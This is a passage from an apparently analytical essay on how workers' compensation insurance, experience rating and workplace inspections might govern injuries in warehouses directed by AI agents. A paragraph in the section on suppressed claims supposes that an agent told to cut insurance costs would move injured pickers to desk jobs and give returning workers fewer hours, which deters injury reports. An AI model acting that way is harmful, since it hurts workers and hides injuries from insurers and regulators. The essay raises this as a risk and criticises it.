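Underwriters Laboratories (UL) dealt with equipment rather than buildings. According to Weil, it started in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of a new and dangerous technology. It tested products such as wire and switches against a standard, and manufacturers could put its mark on those that passed. The mark now appears on billions of products. It is hard to estimate how many fires UL prevented, because building codes and fire brigades improved over the same period.

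Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like a conflict of interest. Weil thinks the arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt, so they want serious tests. That reasoning is weaker in a workplace, where the employer chooses the equipment but workers may be hurt by it. American safety law partly addresses this problem by requiring that a recognised laboratory approve much of the electrical equipment used at work. Certification is also reliable only if the product in use matches the one the laboratory tested, which is not a reasonable assumption for an AI agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months.

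### Loss-control engineers and the 88 percent figure

Most American states passed workers' compensation laws in the 1910s. Insurers then had to pay for injuries, so they hired engineers to prevent them. In this work, which insurers call loss control, an engineer reads a firm's past claims, walks through the plant, recommends measures such as guards or a different layout, and returns to see whether the firm has acted. Logue reports anecdotal evidence that compensation insurers are among the most active insurers in telling customers what to change.

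Some insurers also did research. Liberty Mutual ran a laboratory in Massachusetts that measured how much weight people could repeatedly lift, lower, push and carry without excessive strain. Ergonomists still use its tables to design warehouse jobs. The company closed the laboratory in 2017. It had paid for research that its competitors could also use.

Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI, makes a strong claim for these efforts. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) writes that insurers' inspectors and safety engineers got to work once the law had made employers liable, and that improvements in technology and safety practice halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945. The fall may well be real, but it does not show how much insurers contributed. Factories also replaced much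 of their machinery in those years, and state inspectors and the firms' own safety departments were working to prevent injuries too. Measuring the insurers' contribution would require comparing similar firms with and without an active insurer.

The best-known product of insurers' loss control is a statistic from Herbert Heinrich's book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of Travelers, a large Connecticut insurer, attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by people and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and called the remaining 2% unpreventable. He used about 75,000 accident records, some 12,000 from insurers' closed claims files and 63,000 from plant owners' records.

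Heinrich assigned each accident one main cause. If a worker lost a finger while clearing a jam in an unguarded press, the cause could be her reaching in or the missing guard, but not both. This rule shaped the figure as much as the accidents did, because most accidents have several causes, and almost any accident at a machine includes something a person did just before it.

Later critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, also objected to the records. Supervisors had written many of the original reports, and a supervisor who blamed a machine would have been blaming equipment he was responsible for. The files have not survived, so nobody can reclassify the cases. Even a better sample would not give the right percentage, because when an accident required both a missing guard and a worker reaching into the machine, there is no correct way to divide the cause between them.

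Heinrich himself advised employers to correct physical hazards, but the figure still had practical consequences. A manager who believes that workers' mistakes cause nearly nine in ten accidents will tend to spend money on training, posters and discipline, which are at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

Insurers could repeat this error with AI agents. Suppose a driverless truck hits a picker, and the claims file records that she "left the marked walkway". The file may not show that the agent had raised her target that afternoon, or that she could meet it only by cutting across the truck lane. To learn from the claim, an insurer would need to collect the instructions the agent gave during that shift and the version of the model that issued them.

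### Five premises and their objections

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, made the modern case that private insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. Their argument can be set out as five premises:

1. The insurer pays for the loss.
2. It can observe a firm's precautions.
3. It can put a price on missing precautions, or require them.
4. It gains when accidents fall.
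5. The losses it pays match the harm that society wants to prevent.

An insurer for which all five hold has both the motive and the means to regulate. Ben-Shahar and Logue consider officials worse placed to do so, because their pay doesn't depend on results and they inspect only a small sample of what they regulate. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that the two expect far too much of insurance. Logue has since published a list of the limits of regulation by insurance.

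In a shorter version of the article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that once a firm has paid its premium, the insurer saves money on every accident that is prevented. But most policies last only a year. Logue writes that an insurer has little reason to push for a precaution that takes five years to pay off, because the firm may have another insurer by then. In workers' compensation, the incentive to prevent accidents works well for sudden injuries. If a truck crushes a picker's foot in March, whoever insured the warehouse in March pays, even if the treatment lasts ten years. The incentive is much weaker for gradual injuries. A picker whose shoulder gives out after six years may have worked under three insurers, none of which had much to gain from slowing the AI agent down.

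Insurers check precautions through long application forms and site surveys, and they pool their data through rating bureaus. Continuous monitoring can also make policyholders safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored.

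Sending an engineer to monitor a firm with 20 staff costs almost as much as sending one to a firm with 200. Trout reports that small policies get standard terms and little individual attention, while those with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Compensation insurers therefore probably know their large customers fairly well but know their small ones mainly through their claims.

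An AI agent makes an insurer's site visits less informative but could make monitoring cheaper. A visiting engineer can see that a machine guard is missing, but not what pick rate the agent will set next week. If the agent logs its decisions, the insurer could check every rate it has set, much as a car insurer checks a driver's braking. The deployer would have to agree to share the log, and the vendor might have to make one available.

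Ben-Shahar and Logue contrast government mandates with insurers' menus of optional precautions. A regulator has to decide whether every warehouse needs a certain sensor, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each firm decide whether the discount justifies the cost. Insurers also turn vague legal duties into specific instructions. For example, a duty to take reasonable care with automated vehicles might become a speed limit of four miles an hour in shared aisles.

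An insurer can enforce a safety instruction only through the contract. Logue notes that an insurer can raise the premium, cancel the policy or use other contractual remedies, but cannot compel anyone to comply. If the instruction is expensive to follow, the firm may find an insurer that doesn't require it.

Compulsory workers' compensation weakens these contractual threats further. Other insurers can refuse a claim when the customer has broken the conditions, but a compensation insurer generally has to pay the injured picker even if her employer ignored every recommendation, because the benefits belong to her regardless of fault. Refusing to insure the employer is also a weaker threat, because American states provide cover of last resort through a state fund or a shared pool. A warehouse that insurers reject usually pays more and keeps operating. The premium is therefore the main sanction,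 and its strength depends on the formula used to calculate it.

Insurers that find cheap ways to reduce accidents can charge less and win customers. But rivals can win those customers back, a problem Trout takes from Abraham and Schwarcz. If an insurer spends $20,000 helping a warehouse set safe limits for its agent, another insurer that has spent nothing can offer the now safer warehouse a lower premium the next year. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in reducing losses, including a study of public housing insurance in Switzerland.

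*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) takes the objection further and argues that insurers can profit from more risk, because risk creates demand for insurance. This seems less of a worry in workers' compensation, where employers have to buy insurance however safe they become, so an insurer can't lose its whole market by getting better at prevention.

American insurers also risk being sued for inspecting badly. They don't have to inspect a customer's premises, but courts in most states hold that an insurer that does so must take reasonable care if others rely on its work. The exclusive remedy rule protects the employer from an injured worker's lawsuit, but it doesn't always protect the insurer. Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases against insurers for negligent inspection, 107 of which involved workers' compensation. In a 1964 Illinois case, an insurer had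 inspected a construction platform that later fell six storeys, killing seven workers and injuring others. The insurer's publicity, which had promoted its inspections as a benefit to customers, counted against it.

Officials at large insurers told Logue that fear of such suits makes them reluctant to get too involved in customers' safety decisions. He could not verify this, since only the insurers have the data. Some states have passed laws that shield insurers from these claims, and many policies state that inspections are solely for the insurer's benefit. This disclaimer makes inspections much less useful, because a firm that shouldn't rely on an inspection has less reason to act on it. An insurer that approved a warehouse's AI agent would take on a similar legal risk, with much less experience of what a competent review involves.

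Workers' compensation doesn't cover pain or the full lost wage, so an injury costs the insurer less than it costs the worker. If a back injury does $150,000 of harm and costs the insurer $80,000, preventing one for $100,000 is worthwhile for society, but the insurer would lose $20,000 by paying for it. The insurer's calculation also leaves out injuries that workers never report.

An insurer can also cut its costs without preventing any harm, which Trout calls the most severe way regulation by insurance fails. He cites research finding that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. No-fault compensation reduces this problem because an employer can't escape payment by showing that it was careful, and it gains little by hiding evidence of carelessness. The insurer can still argue that the injury did not come from work, which is much easier to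 do with exhaustion or anxiety than with a crushed foot. Exhaustion and anxiety are among the likelier effects of an agent that sets the pace of work.

In compulsory workers' compensation, the premises that insurers pay for losses and gain from preventing them hold reasonably well for sudden injuries in large firms. Insurers have less power to require precautions than in ordinary insurance, and insured losses are a poor match for harm when the damage is gradual or psychological.

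### Trout's net regulatory effect

Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that deductibles and inspections limit the moral hazard created by insurance but don't amount to regulation, because insurers rarely reduce risk below what it would have been without insurance. These measures restore only some of the care that policyholders stop taking once they are insured.

Trout accepts that test and asks when insurers could pass it. He finished the research before he joined AIUC, which did not pay for it, but his employer would benefit if policymakers adopted his conclusions. He starts with the level of care that would be best for society, where one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one more dollar of harm. Real firms fall short of it because of what he calls background distortions. A firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it could cause, for example, or its managers may be overconfident, or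 competition may punish whoever slows down. Insurance then has two opposite effects. Moral hazard lowers care further, and the insurer's own efforts raise it. As a sum:

care with insurance = best level − distortions − moral hazard + insurer's effort

Insurance improves safety overall if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Suppose the best level of safety spending for a warehouse is $100,000 a year, but overconfidence and competition reduce it to $70,000. Moral hazard from insurance cuts another $25,000, and an active insurer's efforts add back $40,000, so spending ends up at $85,000 and the warehouse is safer than it was without insurance. If the insurer only sends leaflets, which add perhaps $5,000, spending falls to $50,000. Without overconfidence and competition, the firm would already spend the right amount, and insurance could not improve on it.

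How effective workers' compensation looks depends on what it is compared with. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that it reduces injuries more effectively than lawsuits over fault or direct government regulation. Even if they are right, much of the reduction may come from the law that made employers pay for every injury, and that law gives a large employer that pays its workers' claims itself at least as strong an incentive to prevent injuries as an insured one. Insurance probably matters more for a small firm. One death could bankrupt a company with ten staff, so it has less to lose than the harm it might cause, and a premium makes it pay for some of that risk in advance.

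Trout expects insurers to be most effective against rare catastrophes and least effective against small, frequent accidents. He cites studies in which insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm, while insurance against routine pollution had a weak effect or even made firms more careless. Most work injuries are closer to routine pollution, so his framework gives less reason for optimism about compensation insurers than his remark about halved injury rates does. A fault in an agent that directs trucks in 500 warehouses would be closer to a catastrophe, and insurers might give it more attention than they give back injuries.

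Nearly all the prominent success stories involve mutuals rather than stock companies, which belong to investors. Trout argues that this is because a mutual returns the savings from prevention to the firms responsible for them, and because members know one another's business, which makes them harder to deceive, and can put pressure on careless members. Specialisation may explain part of the advantage, since most mutuals serve one industry. American Nuclear Insurers is a stock company, but it covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what its inspectors find.

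The German accident insurers before 1914 do not fit this argument well. They were specialised mutuals with their own inspectors, yet many of their boards resisted finer risk classes. The New England mutuals could expel a Rhode Island mill owner who neglected his sprinklers, but the German insurers had to cover every firm in their branch. The pressure to charge firms according to their risk therefore had to come from the Imperial Insurance Office.

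## Premiums that follow a firm's accident record

A workers' compensation insurer influences an employer mainly through the premium. Under experience rating, which ties the premium to the firm's own claims, the strength of that influence depends on how much a claim raises the premium and how soon the increase takes effect.

### Class rates, experience rating and credits for precautions

American insurers start with a class rate, an average price per $100 of payroll for employers in the same kind of work. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* (2021) illustrates this with a roofing company that pays $63.17 per $100 for its roofers and $0.75 for its clerks. NCCI, the National Council on Compensation Insurance, is the rating bureau that collects insurers' claims data and calculates experience ratings for most states.

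A class rate alone gives a firm little reason to prevent accidents, which was the problem with the German mutuals before 1914. Experience rating therefore multiplies the class premium by a factor called the experience modification, or mod. The mod is below 1 for a firm with a better record than its class and above 1 for a firm with a worse one.

Insurers can also reward precautions directly. For a schedule credit, an underwriter looks at the workplace and takes a percentage off the premium, within state limits, for features such as good machine guards. A safety bonus refunds part of what a firm spent on a particular measure, such as a lifting aid. A warehouse that sets a fixed cap on its agent's pick rate could earn a credit or a bonus within the year, while experience rating would reward it only after its claims fell.

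### The American formula

NCCI compares what a firm's claims cost, usually over three years, with what it would expect from an average firm with the same payroll in the same classes. It splits each claim in two. The first $18,000, the figure in most states in 2021, is the primary loss, and anything above that is the excess loss. The mod is then

M = (Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B) / (E + B)

- Ap is the firm's actual primary losses.
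- Ae is its actual excess losses, up to a state limit per claim.
- E is its expected losses, which are its payroll in hundreds of dollars times the expected loss rate for its class.
- Ee is the part of E that NCCI expects to be excess.
- W is the weight on the firm's own excess losses, between 0 and 1. It rises with the size of the firm.
- B is the ballast, an amount that stops a single claim from moving the mod too far. It also rises with size.

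The formula counts only part of a firm's own excess losses and uses the class average for the rest, in the term (1 − W) × Ee. A firm whose losses are exactly as expected gets a mod of 1.

The split makes frequent accidents count for more than expensive ones. Ten $5,000 claims count entirely as primary, but only $18,000 of a single $50,000 claim does. NCCI reasons that the cost of an accident depends heavily on chance. For example, a death costs far more if the worker leaves a spouse and young children. Most states also count only 30% of a claim for medical treatment alone, so that employers are less tempted to pay the doctor themselves and hide the accident from the insurer.

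### Two back injuries at a warehouse

A warehouse has 200 staff and a payroll of $8 million (all the figures in this example are invented). At a class rate of $3 per $100 of payroll, its premium before the mod is $240,000 a year. Its expected losses over three years are $360,000, of which $234,000 is excess. W is 0.20 and B is $70,000. Over those three years it has eleven ordinary claims, ten of $9,000 and one of $60,000. In March 2026 its scheduling agent raises the pick rate, and two pickers injure their backs. Each injury costs the insurer $80,000.

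| | Without the two injuries | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual primary losses (Ap) | $108,000 | $144,000 |
| Actual excess losses (Ae) | $42,000 | $166,000 |
| Top of the fraction | $373,600 | $434,400 |
| Bottom of the fraction | $430,000 | $430,000 |
| Mod | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Premium per year | $208,800 | $242,400 |

If the policy renews each January, the 2026 injuries add $33,600 a year, or 16%, to the firm's premium from January 2028 until January 2031. The increase is delayed because insurers have until 18 months after a policy begins to value its claims and report them. Over the three years, the firm pays about $100,000 extra for injuries that cost the insurer $160,000.

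That may not be enough to change the firm's mind. If two such injuries happen every year, the extra premium levels off at about $100,000 a year, so the firm still comes out ahead if the faster pace saves it $200,000 a year. The formula also limits how much of each claim counts, so even a death can raise the mod surprisingly little. With a state limit of $250,000 per claim, which NCCI uses in its illustration, a fatal truck accident that costs $500,000 would raise this warehouse's mod by 0.15, hardly more than the two back injuries did.

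### Why small firms are barely rated

An insurer can learn very little about how dangerous a small firm is from its accident record. If serious accidents happen to 5 in every 1,000 workers a year, a firm with ten staff has an 86% chance of going three years without one. A firm of the same size that is twice as dangerous still has a 74% chance. A warehouse with 200 staff would average three serious accidents in that time, or six if it were twice as dangerous, and that difference is easier to see.

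NCCI's formula therefore gives small firms a low W, and very small firms get no rating. In NCCI's example, a state requires $12,000 of premium over the latest two years, or an average of $6,000 a year over the whole period. At a rate of $3 per $100 of payroll, a firm with four workers earning $40,000 each would pay $4,800 a year, too little to qualify, so its mod would stay at 1.00 regardless of its accident record. NCRB, North Carolina's rating bureau, says the plan also caps the size of a mod.

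Insurers tie premiums more closely to accident records for larger firms, so researchers can test the effect of this link by comparing large and small firms. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, used data on 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979 and found that higher benefits raised injury rates less in larger firms. The result was clearest for the frequency of all injuries.

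Small firms may respond better to other approaches. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a field experiment, covering 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, that encouraged managers and workers to deal with safety together. Firms in the treatment group did more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents, without hiring more people.

### Whether it prevents injuries

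The most favourable estimate concerns deaths, which employers can hardly hide. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on workplace deaths. They estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation, because the incentive from higher premiums outweighed any loss of care among workers. Every state already had compensation by 1982, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. It also covers the whole compensation system rather than experience rating alone.

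When states first introduced workers' compensation, the results differed by industry. Fishback and Kantor (2000) report in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that compensation laws were associated with a 28% higher death rate in coal mining across 23 states between 1903 and 1930. A separate analysis by Buffum put the increase at 19%. Chelius found that the laws were associated with fewer deaths from machinery in 26 states, but Buffum reanalysed the data, found a smaller effect and could not rule out that there was none.

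Fishback and Kantor attribute the contrast to the employer's cost of preventing accidents. A factory owner could guard a gear cheaply, and a foreman could see 60 workers in two hours. Miners worked alone in distant rooms and were paid by the ton, so a man might finish loading his car before he propped the roof. Constant supervision would have cost the mine more than paying the claims. Better reporting of deaths may also account for some of the increase.

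A warehouse run by an AI agent is closer to the factory in this respect. The firm can cap the pick rate at almost no cost, and the agent already records what everyone is doing, so a premium tied to injuries ought to have some effect. But if the firm pays its pickers a bonus per item, they have the same reason to hurry as the miners.

Reviews of experience rating are cautiously positive. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod, 2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, but it found only a few studies, most of which used crude measures or natural experiments. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) again rated the evidence as moderate, with six studies on introducing experience rating and seven on making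 it stronger. "Moderate" describes the number, quality and consistency of the studies, not the size of the effect.

Two later studies had much more data. Tompa and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, followed 21,558 firms in Ontario from 1998 to 2007. The province made its experience rating much stronger in 2004, and claim rates fell on all seven measures. However, the declines continued a longer trend, and the change applied to every firm, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Some kinds of claim also responded in periods when others did not, and the researchers suspected that firms were partly managing claims and costs.

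*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (2023), a study by California's rating bureau, the WCIRB, compared employers that had just become large enough to qualify for experience rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industries. Within three years, claim frequency had fallen 17% more among the newly rated employers. This is probably the best recent evidence that experience rating changes what firms do, though it comes from an organisation that calculates the ratings.

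The bureau also found that employers whose mod rose from below 1 to above 1 became about 5% less likely to have any claim by the third year, relative to other rated employers. I would expect some of that drop anyway, since a firm whose mod has just jumped has often had an unlucky few years. The relative fall in claim frequency was 2% for the smallest employers, 8% for medium-sized ones and 5% for the largest. The WCIRB suggests that small firms lack the resources to respond, and that large ones often have big deductibles, so they already pay for many of their injuries.

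### Suppressed and contested claims

The Ontario and California studies count claims, and a firm can reduce its claims without preventing injuries. It can pressure workers not to report injuries, or it can contest the claims they make. Injured Workers Online, a campaigning site, describes employers who dismiss an injured worker for an unrelated reason. The worker may then lose the wage benefit, and the claim stops affecting the employer's rating.

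Firms can also misreport what work their employees do. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, used federal accident investigations to identify deaths during tasks outside a worker's official duties. When states made workers' compensation more expensive, workers earned a higher wage premium for the risk of dying in such tasks. Makowsky and Bacon read this as evidence that firms report workers under safer job classes and then pay them extra for the dangerous work. The evidence is indirect, but firms have a clear motive, because a roofer costs 84 times as much to insure as a clerk.

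The Institute for Work & Health (2021) estimated claim suppression in British Columbia, which also uses experience rating, by surveying 699 people who had had a work injury or disease in the previous three years. The estimate ranges from 3.7% to 13.0% of those surveyed, with the lower end more likely. The low figure covers the 26 people who lost at least two days of work but did not claim because they feared trouble or their employer pressured them. The high figure covers everyone whose employer threatened them or asked them not to report lost time, including some who claimed anyway.

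About 187 people in the survey lost two or more days and filed a claim. Even on the low figure, the other 26 would have raised the number of such claims by roughly 14% if they had filed too. If experience rating caused all of that suppression, which nobody has shown, it could account for a good part of the 17% fall in California. The survey also deliberately included more people from groups likely to face pressure.

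Defenders of experience rating can point out that pressure is not the main reason workers don't file claims. Among people who lost at least two days of work and did not file, 40% did not know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and 36% thought filing was not worth the time. Only 14% mentioned pressure, including pressure from colleagues. Contesting a doubtful claim is also legitimate, and helping someone return early to suitable work may be good for them. Mansfield (2012), a critical literature review, left open whether some of the unwanted behaviour would be less common without experience rating.

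Firms can make claim suppression worse by giving bonuses to accident-free teams. Of the employers whom workers described as suppressing claims, 41% ran such a scheme, compared with 6% of other employers. These staff bonuses differ from the bonuses an insurer gives for buying safer equipment.

An AI agent could suppress claims without any manager intending it. If a warehouse tells its agent to reduce insurance costs, the agent may move an injured picker to a desk job the same day, because a claim without lost wages counts at only 30% of its cost in the premium calculation. An agent that allocates shifts by recent output might give fewer hours to people returning from an injury. Their colleagues would notice and might hesitate to report their own injuries.

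### German surcharges and bonuses

Germany's Social Code now requires the Berufsgenossenschaften to apply the surcharges or discounts that many boards avoided before 1914, but lets each insurer decide their size. The VBG insures banks, offices, software companies, data centres and call centres, so many of its members are likely to be early users of agents. Under the VBG's statutes (*Satzung*), a firm's basic contribution is still its payroll multiplied by its risk class and a common rate.

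The VBG also adds a surcharge for a bad accident record. A firm gets one point for an accident that costs more than €10,000 in the year, 50 for a new accident pension above the same threshold and 100 for a death. The VBG divides the points by the firm's contribution and compares the result with the average for its class. A firm at more than twice the average pays 2.5% extra, and one at more than three times the average pays 5%. On a contribution of €50,000, the largest surcharge is €2,500. The surcharge arrives by the end of the following year, sooner than in America, but it is too small to influence many decisions.

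The exclusions matter more for agents. Occupational diseases don't count towards the surcharge, so a disorder that develops gradually from working at an agent's pace would not affect it, even if the VBG recognised the disorder as an occupational disease. Accidents for which someone outside the firm was solely to blame don't count either. If a faulty software update led to an accident, the deployer might argue that the vendor was solely to blame. It would have to prove this within three months of lodging its objection, and I doubt many deployers could, because they chose the agent and decided what it could control.

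The bonus scheme is more promising. Since January 2026 the statutes have put particular emphasis on preventing psychological strain. The VBG pays up to 40% of the cost of a measure from a published catalogue, with an annual limit of €10,000 plus 0.1% of the firm's payroll, capped at €50,000. The firm must show a documented risk assessment and have corrected any known safety violations. The VBG always checks when it expects to pay €10,000 or more. Only firms in classes with many or costly accidents can apply until the end of 2027, after which all member firms can.

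### Payroll, delay and missing codes

Payroll is a sensible basis for insuring wages because benefits rise with wages. It works less well when software replaces some of the staff and directs the rest. Suppose driverless trucks that the agent controls replace 40 of the warehouse's 200 workers, and the remaining 160 have as many injuries in total as all 200 did. The class premium falls at once from $240,000 to $192,000. With the mod still at 0.87, the firm's bill falls from about $209,000 to $167,000.

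The mod later reverses only about a third of the premium reduction. Expected losses fall with payroll while actual losses do not, so after a few years the mod climbs to about 0.94 and the bill to $180,000 (if W and B stay the same). If many warehouses do the same, the bureau will eventually raise the class rate, but then firms without agents will pay more too. Part of a premium cut is usually justified, because fewer workers are exposed to injury.

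Lower premiums give a firm little reason to replace office staff. At NCCI's illustrative rate for clerks, ten planners who earn $60,000 each add $4,500 a year to the premium, compared with $600,000 in wages. The more serious problem is that the premium does not depend on how many people the agent now directs.

Temporary staffing widens that gap. In Germany, the VBG insures temporary work firms, while the BGHW insures many of the warehouses that use their workers. If a warehouse's AI agent sets too fast a pace, injuries to temporary pickers go on the staffing firm's record with the VBG.

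The delay in experience rating is a separate problem. In the worked example, a vendor that updates its model monthly would have released about 20 versions between the injuries in March 2026 and the first premium increase in January 2028. A firm that fixed the problem in April 2026 would still pay higher premiums until the end of 2030. Even with the delay, a manager who foresees the increase has a reason to be careful beforehand.

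Claims data also don't show whether an agent was involved. NCCI's rating worksheet lists the type of injury, whether the claim is still open and what it cost. American insurers separately record a cause, such as lifting or a collision with a vehicle, and they would record an injury that an agent contributed to under one of those causes. As of late 2026, no rating bureau or accident insurer appears to have introduced a claim code for AI agents. *AI In Workers Compensation* (2025), a presentation by the research institute WCRI to American state legislators, did not discuss how to code injuries that involve AI.

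### Possible repairs

Adding a claim code would be the cheapest fix, and rating bureaus can do this quickly, as they did for COVID-19 within months in 2020. The claim form could include questions about whether an agent had set the injured person's task, pace or hours, or controlled a vehicle involved in the accident, and which version was running. It would need an "unknown" option, because supervisors often won't know. It should also record the agent's involvement without assigning blame, because Heinrich's 88% figure came from the mistake of assigning each accident a single cause.

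Insurers would also need to ask on the policy whether each firm uses agents and for what, so that they could calculate a claim rate. Fifty claims involving agents would be alarming if a hundred warehouses used them but reassuring if five thousand did.

With such data, insurers could base part of the premium on agent activity. The EY consultant whom Snape quotes points to vehicle policies that charge different rates for manual and autonomous driving, and expects insurers to separate human-operated, hybrid and fully autonomous workplaces. Insurers could count the hours people work to targets that an agent sets, and the hours driverless trucks spend in aisles with people in them. These would be better measures than the number of decisions an agent makes, because a single change to the pick rate affects a whole shift, while an agent can print thousands of labels without hurting anyone. VBG members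 already report total hours worked, so the first measure would extend an existing form. Until insurers had enough data to set different rates, a firm whose agent slowed down a dangerous shift would pay the same per hour as one whose agent sped it up.

Credits for audited precautions could start sooner, because they don't depend on years of claims. An insurer might take 10% off the class premium, or $24,000 a year for the example warehouse, if the agent has no permission to exceed a fixed pick rate and the trucks have built-in speed limits. These controls are outside the model, so the audit remains useful after a model update, whereas a test of the model itself might be out of date within a month. The reviews by Tompa and his colleagues covered premiums that follow claims, so they provide no direct evidence that these credits would reduce injuries.

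The VBG could similarly add such controls to the catalogue for its bonus scheme. It fixes each catalogue for several years, so an entry on agents would have to be general. The scheme also can't pay for anything the law already requires.

Insurers could also use warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt, such as the number of emergency stops per hour of driving. That would shorten the delay from years to weeks. But if every emergency stop raised the premium, the firm would have a reason to make the sensors less sensitive.

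## What workplace inspections achieve, and how an agent could be inspected

An inspector can look at a workplace before anyone is hurt, while an insurer that relies on claims learns of a hazard only after it has injured someone. Firms can also discourage workers from claiming.

### What an inspector may do

British inspectors get their powers from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. They can enter a workplace at any reasonable time, test equipment, copy documents and require people to answer questions. They can also order a firm to leave the scene of an accident untouched. If the firm is breaking the law, they can issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for complying. A prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious injury, and it usually stays in force while the firm appeals. Inspectors cannot fine a firm themselves, so they prosecute and a court sets the fine.

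OSHA's inspectors can also enter workplaces, demand records and question workers in private, though an employer may insist on a warrant. OSHA itself proposes fines, which in 2025 could reach $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. But if an employer refuses to stop dangerous work, OSHA needs a court order to halt it. A British inspector could therefore stop a warehouse's driverless trucks the same day, while an American one might have to persuade a federal judge first. German state inspectors can order measures directly, much as the accident insurers' inspectors can.

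Some inspections follow an accident or a complaint, and others are planned. DGUV Forum (2023) describes planned visits both to firms whose accident records stand out and to firms picked at random. After an accident, the inspector reconstructs one event, which for an AI agent means finding out which version was running that day and what data it was using. On a planned visit, the inspector looks for what could go wrong next, so the agent's permissions matter more than its past actions.

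### Whether inspections reduce injuries

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can mislead. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* notes that OSHA sends many inspectors to places that have recently had injuries or complaints. These places may be unusually dangerous, or may just have had a bad year. The better studies therefore use inspections that an agency assigned by lottery or fixed cutoff.

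California's inspectorate chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the inspectorate had not chosen. After an inspection, injury rates fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% relative to the comparison group. The published confidence intervals, which appear to be in logarithms, convert to reductions of about 2% to 16% for injury rates and 8% to 40% for costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' survival.

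The study measured injuries by compensation claims, so some of the fall could have come from firms discouraging claims. The drop in costs makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because expensive injuries are harder to hide. The researchers also did not know which firms had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to pick comparison firms by industry, region and size. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the study's title, rates the causal evidence as moderate.

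Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. In a later study of the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same researchers (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

The team's pre-specified analysis gave a smaller effect. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, the analysis covered 13,251 establishments, and being randomly chosen for inspection reduced injuries with days away from work by 3% over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen establishments, so the effect of an inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed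 statistical significance (p = 0.07). It is also conservative, because OSHA inspected 24% of the unchosen establishments within three years. The researchers tried to adjust for those later visits in their working paper, which may explain part of the gap between 4% and 9%.

Inspections look cheap on either estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 on average, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 or $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what firms spent on repairs.

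Other research on the same programme found a more limited effect. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate above which OSHA targeted workplaces for inspection. Inspections reduced cases with days away from work, restricted duties or job transfers, but only in the following calendar year. Other kinds of case did not change. The effect was clearer in manufacturing than in health services.

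The US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect in either a randomised trial or a comparison around the cutoff. The trial had 2,520 worksites. A study five times as large only just detected a 4% reduction, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular country. The two most recent studies together showed an 11% lower risk. No study in the update looked at occupational diseases. German accident insurers declined to provide reports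 on their own inspections, citing data protection. The current effect of those inspections on injuries is therefore unknown, although the insurers' inspectors make far more visits than the state inspectorates.

The trial most relevant to an agent that sets hours and pace also had the most discouraging results. *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools* reports on home care services in 96 Norwegian municipalities, which researchers randomly assigned to an inspection, a guidance workshop or neither. Staff answered questionnaires before the intervention and six and twelve months later. Inspections did not improve psychosocial or physical working conditions. Workshops seemed to give staff more control over decisions and work intensity, but these effects were no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

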